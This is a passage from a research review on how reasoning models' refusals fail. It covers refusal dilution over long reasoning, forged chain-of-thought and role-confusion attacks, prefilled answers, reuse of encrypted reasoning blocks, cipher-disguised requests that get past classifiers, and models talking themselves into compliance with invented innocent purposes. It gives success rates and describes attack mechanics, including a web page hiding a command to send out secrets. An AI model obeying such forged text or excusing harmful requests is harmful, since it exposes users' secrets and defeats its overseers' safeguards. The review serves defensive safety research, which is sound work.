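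In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace weakened refusals to the start of the reasoning. They compared three distilled R1 models with chat models from the same families. The refusal signals were fairly close while the models read a harmful request, but the reasoning models' signal dropped at the first token of their reasoning. The effect was strong in two of the pairs and much weaker in the third. The reasoning models nearly always opened with an agreeable word such as "Okay", even when they later refused. Making them open with a single word about safety cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another.

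*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, from a group at Princeton, also suggests that models decide early whether to refuse. A probe could predict the decision from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one prompt that ended in refusal and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly between 84% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. After about a fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. In many chains, the model appeared to deliberate, swinging between reasons to help and reasons to refuse, but 71% to 92% of those swings had no measurable effect on the answer. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point also made no difference.

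Both findings can be true, although it is hard to see how tens of thousands of further tokens could dilute an outcome that is nearly fixed after a fifth of the chain. The Princeton group lengthened the reasoning after the model had considered the request and settled its response. In Zhao's attack the harmless reasoning came first, so it could have shaped the model's state when it began considering the request. Neither group took the Princeton readings during Zhao's attack, which would test this explanation.

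### Is length itself the problem?

No independent group appears to have repeated Zhao's attack and published the result by December 2026. Several have tested the broader idea that length weakens refusal, with mixed results.

The clearest support comes from DeepSeek's R1 models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports tests that capped reasoning length at three model sizes. On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell steadily as the cap dropped from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten, and it was lowest with reasoning switched off. On a set of known jailbreaks, the rate stayed high down to 32 tokens and fell only when almost no reasoning was left. For those jailbreaks, whether the model reasoned at all mattered more than how long it reasoned. All of these reasoning chains were also short compared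 with Zhao's.

Evidence from long documents points the other way. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 models on 100 plainly worded harmful requests placed inside contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. At the full length, the models still responded safely 95% of the time on average. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models in which Zhao and colleagues saw the refusal signal fade, responded safely 99% of the time. If attention were spread equally, a 50-token request would get less than 0.1% of the total at that length, so these models must have been attending to it selectively. However, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of safe responses fell from 100% in the short version to 55%.

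In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that longer contexts did not consistently raise or lower refusal rates. They gave harmful tasks to AI agents (models that carry out work with software tools) and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, though the results section describes only a halving. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate throughout. At these lengths, some models also failed at harmless tasks, and Grok 4 Fast could not complete any of them, so part of the change in refusal rates may reflect a general loss of ability. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

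Most of the text in these last two studies was material for the model to read. In Zhao's attack the model was reasoning, and that seems to matter more than the number of tokens. A model that is already helping with a long problem may keep helping when the harmful request appears as another part of the task. That would explain why long documents leave most refusals intact while long reasoning does not, but it is a guess that needs a direct test, with the same request and the same length of text in both conditions.

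### Remedies

Zhao and colleagues doubt that blocking particular prompts will be enough. They suggest monitoring the refusal signal across a model's layers, penalising dilution of that signal in training, and making the model keep attending to harmful words however long it reasons, but they tested none of these. The last requires a way to identify harmful words, which is much of what a model must do to decide whether to refuse. Other researchers have since tested methods similar to the first two, mostly against ordinary harmful requests or other jailbreaks.

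Monitoring the signal is useful only if something can be done when it drops. *REACT* (October 2026) corrects a model's activations once, early in its reasoning, and then lets it continue normally. When well timed, this made the whole chain much safer. The correction worked best near the start, but probes measured the risk more accurately once the reasoning was under way. Waiting for a clear reading may therefore delay the correction past the point where it works best. Long harmless reasoning makes this harder still, because there may be nothing worrying to detect until late in the chain.

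*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) partly tests a penalty on dilution. Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals, so the method penalises the model during training when its activations drift along a safety direction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty restored safety in both the reasoning and the answers, and the model again behaved like the base model, which had never used extended thinking. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it made the answers safer but left the reasoning unsafe, because the drift was spread over several directions and a penalty on one of them could not prevent all of it.

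Another idea is to repeat the safety check as the model reasons, so that it keeps taking the request into account. The Princeton group tested one such method, in which the model regularly pauses for self-reflection. The test used 2,500 difficult harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
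| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 86.9% | 6.0% → 6.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 38.0% | 21.2% → 43.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 32.7% | 38.5% → 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 29.8% | 44.9% → 42.7% |

The pauses helped in two of the four models but greatly increased false refusals in both. With the pauses, Phi-4-Reasoning refused seven in ten harmless prompts. Two methods that insert safety reminders had broadly similar effects. The reminders seem to have made the models more likely to refuse in general, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These prompts did not test dilution specifically, so repeated checks might help more in a very long chain of reasoning, where the model can drift further, though false refusals would still be a problem.

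*SFCoT* (2026) moves the check outside the model's reasoning. It scores each step separately for safety and intervenes when one looks suspicious. This should resist dilution, because a harmful step gets the same scrutiny after 40,000 harmless tokens as after 40. It also requires an extra check on every step of a potentially very long chain.

A model can also make the safety check once, at the end of its reasoning. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to summarise its intended answer, compare the summary with its safety policy, and only then answer or refuse. In principle this suits long reasoning, because the summary is short, recent and explicit. But the model still makes the check with all its earlier reasoning in context. If that reasoning has already weakened the refusal signal, the check may be weaker too.

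Two studies used less training to repair the failures that the rival accounts describe. Yin and colleagues retrained two distilled R1 models on just 700 of 40,000 safety examples, choosing those where the refusal signal fell furthest before the answer. Harmful answers to direct requests dropped from over 30% to 5% or less, and the models lost only about a point on a demanding test of general knowledge. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained only a single artificial token, placed at the start of the reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model it cut harmful answers to direct requests from 37% to 2%, but one strong jailbreak still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. They suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing whether the model represents the request as harmful at all, in which case a safeguard at the first reasoning token would come too late.

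## How forged reasoning misleads a model

Deliberative alignment is safe only if a model can distinguish its own reasoning from text from other sources. People can easily tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because they hear only the speech. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message, a web page it has opened and its own earlier reasoning as a single stream of tokens.

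Developers' software divides this stream by putting markers around each passage to show its role, which may be system instructions, user text, the model's reasoning, its answer, or output from a tool such as a web browser. Users of a commercial service can't add these markers, because the software neutralises any they type. Models learn to rank system instructions above user requests, to treat tool output as information rather than orders, and to trust their own reasoning.

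The bookshop assistant must never reveal how a novel ends. A customer's message might contain a passage that reads like the assistant's private notes and concludes that the shop allows spoilers today. The label marks the passage as the customer's, so the assistant should treat it as a stranger's claim. If the assistant goes by the passage's style instead, it will act as if it had already worked out that spoilers are allowed.

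In their ICML paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) call this mistake role confusion. They argue that models work out who wrote a passage mainly from its style, and that text imitating a role gains that role's authority.

### Measuring role confusion

Ye and colleagues trained probes to read a token's role from a model's activations. Ordinary conversations would have made poor training data, because in them the label and the style always agree. So the researchers took neutral text from the web and placed identical passages under each of the five labels. Since the words never changed, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. For a token t with activation h, it gives

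$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{chain of thought} \mid h_t)$$

which is the probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning. A matching "Userness" score gives the probability that the model represents it as user text.

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about gardening. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on CoTness, while the user's text scored 3% and the answers 5%. When the researchers removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and 2% on Userness. The probe had learned only the effect of labels, yet it responded to style when the labels were missing or wrong. The model apparently has one internal feature for both "labelled as my reasoning" and "sounds like my reasoning", and style affects it more than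 labels do.

A larger test used 200 real conversations and four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues relabelled users' messages as tool output, which should have reduced their Userness to almost nothing, but it stayed between 76% and 88%. This test covers the boundary between users and tools, which fails in prompt injection. The evidence about reasoning depends more on GPT-OSS-20B, because they found that few models separate reasoning from the other roles as clearly as it does.

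A token's position can mislead a model too. Developers already knew that models follow the later parts of long system instructions less closely. The probes showed that later tokens registered less and less as system text, and inserting extra system labels did not change this. Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and then treat it as a real instruction, which could lead an agent to approve its own actions.

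### From confusion to compliance

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion defeats refusals by having another model write reasoning that imitated the target's style and concluded that the request was allowed. They placed this reasoning in the user's message or in a web page. They had developed the attack in late 2025 for an OpenAI contest to find flaws in its models, and they won. At the time, OpenAI's reasoning models had a terse, distinctive style, with a lot of discussion of safety rules. The researchers think deliberative alignment probably produced this style. If so, training the models to consult their rules also made their reasoning easier to imitate.

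The main test put the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to six OpenAI models. Plain requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate rose above 80% for o4-mini and the two GPT-OSS models, and to between 17% and 52% for three versions of GPT-5. The researchers didn't refine the attack after a failure, so a persistent attacker might have done better.

In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model except GPT-OSS-20B, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

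Ye and colleagues then replaced the plausible justifications in the forged passages with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, which barely changed the success rate (63% versus 60%). A model that was evaluating the argument would have rejected the absurd version. When they instead rewrote the passages to keep the argument but remove the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

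The probes gave matching results before the models wrote anything. Forged passages averaged 79% on CoTness, above the models' own reasoning at 68%, probably because the forgeries exaggerated the style of real reasoning. The rewritten passages averaged 29%. Over 626 attempts, the attack worked 9% of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest. In 1,000 attacks on agents, the researchers varied plain statements about who had written the hidden command, and the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as Userness increased.

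This is strong evidence that style matters, and good evidence that role confusion is the reason. But the researchers rewrote the text, which may change more than its apparent author. A more direct test would keep the text fixed and shift the model's internal activations that represent the text's role, much as Zhao and colleagues did with the refusal direction. All six target models also came from OpenAI, so they probably had similar training and styles.

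Ye and colleagues argue that the same flaw explains other attacks on reasoning, including those in *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Han and colleagues on how fragile such guardrails are in open models.

### The Duke study and what has changed since

A team led from Duke University had already used imitation reasoning against commercial models in early 2025. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 requests for criminal methods, each presented as teaching material. They then added text that resembled the reasoning a model produces when it is already working on an answer. They wanted the model to continue from there without first checking whether it should answer.

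| Model (early 2025) | Attack success rate, request alone | With imitation reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

In some tests, refusals fell from 98% to below 2%. The fall is steep partly because Kuo and colleagues had chosen requests that o1 nearly always refused. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini refused few of the requests even before the attack. The paper's title mentions o3, but the researchers tested a pre-release version of the smaller o3-mini instead.

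The answers were also more harmful than those from earlier attacks. One older method, which encodes the request, succeeded against o1 32% of the time, but its successes averaged about 1.6 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5. Successes with imitation reasoning averaged about 4.5. The exact values are uncertain because an OpenAI model scored the answers, but the gap is large.

Kuo and colleagues didn't test the same content in a different style, as Ye's group later did. The Kuo group's results therefore can't show whether the models mistook the text for their own thoughts or the added detail just made each request look like routine work.

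OpenAI's defences have improved a great deal since then. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the safety research group FAR.AI, GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than o3 against requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack FAR.AI's testers ran. They found no universal jailbreak for it below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less.

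DeepSeek's safeguards are still weak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that one fixed piece of text could get DeepSeek-V4-Pro to give harmful answers to many different requests. DeepSeek can't patch copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

Those tests covered jailbreaks in general. Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own but haven't become any better at identifying who wrote it.

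### Answers begun on the model's behalf

An attacker can forge the start of a model's answer as well as its reasoning. Some interfaces let developers write the first words of a reply, which is useful when a program needs answers in a fixed format. But if those words already agree to help, the model is unlikely to go on to refuse. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested this attack in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with as many as 99.4% when the testers supplied the opening.

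A company can block this by refusing outside text in the model's own turn. When Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) tested models in July 2026 for *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Anthropic's newer models and OpenAI's models did not accept such text, but two older Claude models and every Gemini model in the test still let users write the start of the model's turn. Blocking such text takes a convenient feature away from developers. It also doesn't protect an open-weight model on a private machine, because whoever runs the model controls the whole text stream, including the labels. Nor does it stop forged reasoning in a user's message or a web page, where Ye and colleagues put theirs.

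### Why models recover on ordinary tasks

Researchers reported in 2026 that reasoning models mostly recovered from deliberate changes to their reasoning on ordinary tasks. That seems to conflict with models accepting a shirt colour as a reason to break a rule.

Both results can be true because the two kinds of error leave different evidence. If someone changes a line in a calculation to say that 7 × 8 is 54, the mistake conflicts with facts the model has learned and with the later steps, and the model can redo the multiplication. Training that rewards correct answers also encourages this kind of checking. A forged conclusion that a request is allowed creates no such conflict. Nothing later in the task will fail because the permission was false, and the user's request also favours complying. To catch the forgery, the model has to reconsider a decision it appears to have made already.

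The tests also measure different abilities. On an ordinary task, a model can recover by noticing that a step is wrong, even if it doesn't know who wrote it. A model can resist forged permission most easily if it knows that someone else wrote the text. Otherwise, it has to judge the request again from the beginning.

If this explanation is right, models should get better at rejecting false permissions when training rewards them for it. *AdvChain* (2025) tries this by training a model to correct its own reasoning when it turns harmful. In one test, the researchers took a safe chain of thought, inserted a thought that steered it towards compliance, and had the model continue. They report that the trained model was robust, and suggest that models learn more from correcting bad reasoning than from memorising refusals. *Self-ReSET* (2026) also trains models to recover from unsafe reasoning, and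 its tests include the imitation reasoning that Kuo and colleagues released for DeepSeek-R1.

### Hiding the reasoning

Kuo and colleagues recommended that developers hide safety reasoning, because anyone who reads it can learn to imitate it. OpenAI had already begun hiding it for some dangerous requests in the web version of o3-mini.

Their own results show the limits of this defence. The version of o3-mini they attacked displayed no reasoning, yet imitations based on o1 worked on 98% of attempts. Even o1 showed users only a summary of its reasoning. An attacker may therefore need only a rough idea of how a model reasons, and can get it from a related model or a summary.

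Developers also hide reasoning to stop competitors from distilling cheaper models from it, but this protection is also partial. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that reconstruct detailed reasoning from the questions put to a target model and its answers and summaries. The reconstructions overlapped heavily with the real traces where the researchers could compare them. Student models trained on the reconstructions did better than those trained on the answers and summaries alone. Exact traces are still worth protecting. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own experiments, students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries.

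O'Shei also objects to hiding reasoning at all. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in them. A developer can still run a chain-of-thought monitor on the hidden text, but the customer has to rely on the developer to notice the problem.

### Encryption and the August 2026 exposure

The model needs its hidden reasoning again at the next turn of the conversation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send the reasoning to the customer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request, so the company doesn't have to store it.

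Encryption should also prevent customers from forging reasoning by editing it. Each block carries a code that the company can check, and an edited block fails the check, so the company can reject it. But Panfilov and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the companies accepted genuine blocks outside the conversations that had produced them, including in other people's accounts and often with other models. An attacker could therefore reuse a block elsewhere without altering it.

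This undermined the secrecy of the reasoning as well as its integrity. The researchers collected encrypted blocks from session records that developers had posted publicly, and decoded 315,320 of them. They recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, about one item for every 570 blocks. Those from genuine user sessions included 62 keys to online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. A single working key could matter more to a business than all the other items. Some developers had removed private details from the visible text before posting it, but couldn't read the encrypted part to check it. In other cases, the personal information came from the model's stored memory and never appeared in the user's input.

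The researchers couldn't compare the decoded text with the originals because only the companies hold them. They decoded reasoning about 120 programming problems and compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens each company had reported. The two usually matched closely. These matches, together with the private details that appeared nowhere else in the input, make it unlikely that the decoder invented large parts of the text, though they don't prove that every word is right.

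Panfilov and colleagues found that exposing a model's hidden reasoning could reveal hazardous information even when the model had refused in its visible answer. They also showed that an attacker could put instructions in an encrypted block, where someone reusing a shared session couldn't see them.

Panfilov and colleagues told the companies before publishing and proposed changes to both the encryption and the systems around it. For example, a provider could make a block work only in the conversation and with the model that produced it. Anthropic had already done this in part, since no other Claude model in the July tests could use reasoning from Claude Fable 5. But the looser design let a service move a conversation to another model without losing the reasoning so far, which is useful when a safety classifier reroutes a request. Tighter limits would make such switches less smooth.

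OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation to extract protected reasoning that had begun by the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found another route, in which a flaw in how OpenAI compacts long conversations let reasoning traces move between models.

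OpenAI has since tied each piece of reasoning to the messages that came before it. According to O'Shei, if anyone edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Another check looks for leaked reasoning in the text that a model sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Tying reasoning to its conversation should also stop attackers from reusing genuine reasoning in other conversations, but it doesn't affect forged reasoning written as ordinary text.

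### Teaching a model which thoughts are its own

For ordinary text, Kuo and colleagues suggest separating anything that resembles reasoning from the request and judging the request alone. This would weaken many forgeries, but a filter would have to recognise such text reliably, and some users include it for good reasons, such as to have a model find the mistake in a proof.

Other researchers have tried to make the roles clearer to the model. Some mark a passage's source throughout the text instead of only at its edges. Others build the source into the model's internal representation of each token, or train the model to rank the roles by authority. This training can fail unnoticed, and Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned shortcuts based on a passage's position instead of the roles themselves. Their probes could expose such failures by showing whether a defence has changed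 how a model represents roles or has only taught it to recognise familiar attacks. A service might also use the probes to flag text whose label doesn't match its apparent role, though nobody has yet shown that this works in practice.

Ye and colleagues consider the distrust that now protects the leading closed models a poor substitute for the ability to identify forged reasoning. A model without that ability has to be suspicious of all reasoning, including its own. Attackers can keep adjusting their text until it no longer looks suspicious, and the model spends effort checking genuine thoughts. Its chain of thought also predicts its behaviour less reliably, because the model no longer always acts on its conclusions.

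The last two drawbacks are real, but a model that trusts its own reasoning completely has problems too. A model can reason badly without an attacker, and *AdvChain* and *Self-ReSET* train models to doubt reasoning that has turned unsafe. A model that always knew who wrote each passage would still need some of that doubt, because it could correctly identify a passage as its own and still be wrong to trust it.

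## How reasoning decodes or excuses a harmful request

A model's reasoning can lead to a harmful answer even when the model wrote all of that reasoning itself. If a user hides a forbidden request inside a puzzle, the model may uncover the request by solving the puzzle, then answer it as the last step of the task. If the request is in plain words, the model may recognise the harm and then find reasons to help anyway.

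### Disguised requests

Disguised harmful requests also worked on chat models, because those models could understand kinds of text that their safety training never covered. Wang, Yu and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. Reasoning increases this mismatch, because a model that solves harder ciphers can read more heavily disguised requests.

The best-known example from 2025 is Mousetrap, which makes a model solve a series of small problems before it can read the request. Wang, Liu and colleagues report success rates of up to 98% against models including OpenAI's o1-mini and a Claude Sonnet model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced those models. According to Wang, Yu and colleagues, the models understood the request but failed to identify it as harmful.

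Timing may explain part of this. A model that checks its rules when it first reads the prompt finds only a puzzle, because the harmful text appears later, in the model's own reasoning, when it is already working on the task. To catch that text, the model has to check the rules again at that point, as o1 did in OpenAI's example of an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police.

Greater model ability therefore helps both attackers and defenders. A weak model often can't decode the request, so it gives the attacker nothing useful. A stronger one can decode it and may then comply or refuse. Wang, Yu and colleagues also review tests in which DeepSeek-R1 identified the danger in jailbreak prompts and reasoned safely about them.

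Developers can't rely on disguises to make a model's answers worse, though. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to scientific test questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. The study did not measure how often the models refused.

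An input classifier may be unable to read a disguised request that the main model can decode. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, call this the decode gap. They tested five classifiers protecting two small models that handle both text and images. The classifiers blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text, but only 43.4% of the same requests in one of the disguises tested.

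An attacker can also try several disguises, so Zhang and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of the 11 in their test worked:

$$\text{combined rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \, w_{ij}$$

Here N is the number of requests, and w is 1 if disguise j works on request i and 0 if it doesn't. If three disguises each work on two of ten requests, with no overlap, the average success rate is 20% and the combined rate is 60%. With the best classifier in place, the disguises in the study had an average success rate of 17% to 20%, but at least one disguise worked on 66% of requests to one model and 82% to the other.

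The obvious remedy is to decode the input before screening it. This helped most with disguises that a classifier couldn't read at all, raising the share blocked from zero to between 67% and 90%. But attackers could switch to another disguise, and the best combined attack success rates were still 68% and 70%. Screening the text both before and after decoding lowered the success rate to between 43% and 69%, depending on the classifier and the model. With most of the classifiers, though, the system then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests. Those requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke false refusals, so everyday users would see fewer of them, but this is still a serious drawback.

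AI agents have the same weakness. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes keyword filters that miss encoded instructions, which the agent's model then decodes while working out what to do.

### Innocent purposes that nobody stated

A model can self-jailbreak even when the harmful request is undisguised. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) gives the example of a request for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, with no mention of a security test. The model recognised the problem, but then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and it helped.

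The Brown University researchers studied nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models included two distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Nemotron model from Nvidia and three sizes of s1.1, an openly developed model. Developers had made them by training existing models on harmless reasoning tasks, mainly in mathematics, science and code.

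Yong and Bach gave the models the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before reasoning training, and to between 60% and 95% after it. The scoring was strict, counting an answer as harmful if it contained a single non-trivial detail, but the same standard applied before and after training.

Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the decline. GPT-5 identified the excuses, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 250 examples.

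The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models also classified 95% to 99% of the requests correctly when Yong and Bach simply asked whether each one was safe.

The models did not copy the excuses from their reasoning training data either. s1.1 was trained on only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of its common excuse phrases in them. In *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) blames training on "the average of humanity", adding that "we are a pretty duplicitous species." Human writing may well have supplied the excuses, but the original models had also learned from it and rarely complied, so something in the reasoning training made the models act on the excuses.

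### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach compared the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 with the model it came from to find out what had changed. They found one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm, using a method similar to the one for finding a refusal direction. The two directions were nearly independent, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still tend to answer it.

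Before s1.1 had written any reasoning, its activations already pointed strongly towards compliance with harmful requests. The original model's pointed strongly the other way.

The researchers then tested the excuses in 102 cases they had checked by hand. Whenever the model wrote an excuse, they had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, keeping the earlier reasoning the same.

| Next sentence in the reasoning | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived-harm score |
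|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuse itself therefore shifted the model's internal state. In a further test, the researchers pushed the perceived-harm signal back up just after an excuse. Without the push, the model then gave at least an outline of how to carry out the request about 90% of the time. With a stronger push, the model refused more often.

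These results show that perceived harm affects the answer and that excuses lower perceived harm. They don't show that the model would have refused without the excuse, because the rewriting test measured internal scores, not final answers. The high compliance score before any reasoning suggests that the model was already likely to comply. The Princeton group also found that most swings in a model's deliberation have no measurable effect on its answer. So an excuse may sometimes change the decision and at other times merely accompany it.

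### A broader count of the same failure

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences independently found that models often answer harmful requests after identifying the risk. They tested several reasoning models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many jailbreak tactics. In 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's harmful answers, the model had first identified the risk.

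Mao and colleagues define self-jailbreaking more broadly than Yong and Bach, who limit it to inventing an innocent purpose for the request. In 57% of R1's self-jailbreaking cases, the model decided that adding a warning would make it acceptable to answer. In 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, and in the remaining 2% it followed faulty logic. Only the reinterpretations fit the narrower definition. They make up about 38% of all R1's harmful answers, well within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%. The comparison is rough, because a jailbreak prompt may itself supply the innocent purpose.

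*When Thinking Backfires* also links stronger reasoning to worse behaviour, especially when training or prompting introduces certain reasoning patterns. It traces part of the effect to particular attention heads.

### Repairing the reasoning

To remedy this, Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 from its original model, adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science problems. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model kept its reasoning ability. In a similar model based on Meta's Llama, harmful answers fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

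Jailbreaks still worked more often than plain requests. Three known attacks succeeded between 14% and 17% of the time on the two repaired models, down from 85% or more. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 19.7% and 24.6%. Training on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered the 24.6% rate only to 21.4%, so Yong and Bach suggest that the training data should include attacks as well as plain harmful requests.

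The repaired s1.1 still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it no longer acted on them. This supports the view that an excuse alone doesn't cause compliance. Its compliance score had also fallen, so it may have become too cautious. The tests covered reasoning ability and harmful requests but not false refusals, which full STAR-1 training had sharply increased in a distilled R1 model. Training on only fifty examples may cause a smaller increase, but a developer would need to test for this.

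Mao and colleagues correct the step where the reasoning goes wrong. One version of their method rewrites the faulty analysis and trains the model on the corrected reasoning. The other keeps the faulty analysis, adds a self-check after it, and trains the model only on the self-check and the answer so that it doesn't learn to imitate the mistake.

The rewriting version cut Qwen3-32B's average rate of harmful responses across five safety tests from 39.8% to 6.1%. The model's average score on mathematics, science and coding barely changed, from 85.8 to 84.9. STAR-1 training left the same model with a harmful-response rate of 14.9% and a reasoning score of 77.0. Mao and colleagues' approach needs much more data than Yong and Bach's 50 examples, since it started from 15,000 harmful requests.

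### When the benefit of the doubt is right

Some users really are security professionals hired to test a shop's defences. They may send the same words as a thief, so a model that assumes bad intent will refuse them.

Suppose that a fraction p of the people who send a particular request mean harm. Let b be the benefit of an answer to each honest user and c the damage from an answer to each malicious one. Answering does more good than harm when

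$$(1 - p)\,b > p\,c$$

If one sender in 100 means harm, answering is worthwhile as long as the damage is less than 99 times the benefit. Developers can't measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows what is wrong with self-jailbreaking. A model that imagines an innocent purpose has learned nothing about the sender, so it shouldn't lower its estimate of p, the probability that the sender means harm. Adding a warning to a full set of instructions does little to reduce c, the damage they could do.

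A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of intent, because anyone can claim one. Attackers can also choose wording that hides their intent, and *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) scores jailbreak prompts on how closely they resemble normal ones.

### Limiting the answer

Safe completions, the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, make the decision depend less on guessing p. The model limits the detail in its answer, which can greatly reduce c while preserving much of b. Under the revised policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the test is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not instructions. Intent still matters in extreme cases, so if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information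 it would give to someone else.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with the refusal-trained o3. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is also more capable in many ways, so these differences can't all be attributed to its safety training.

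The cleaner comparison is between two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. However, automated grading found the safe-completion model slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably minor.

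*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and aims to make it more constructive.

*SkillShield* (2026) argues that coding agents should either refuse a request entirely or carry it out normally, rather than compromise. An agent that builds a malicious program but swaps in a harmless target has still built most of what the user asked for, because the user can change the target back. This objection is good when the danger lies in the program's structure, but it applies less to a written answer that leaves out the dangerous details, since the user would still have to find them elsewhere.

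### When an honest user needs the detail

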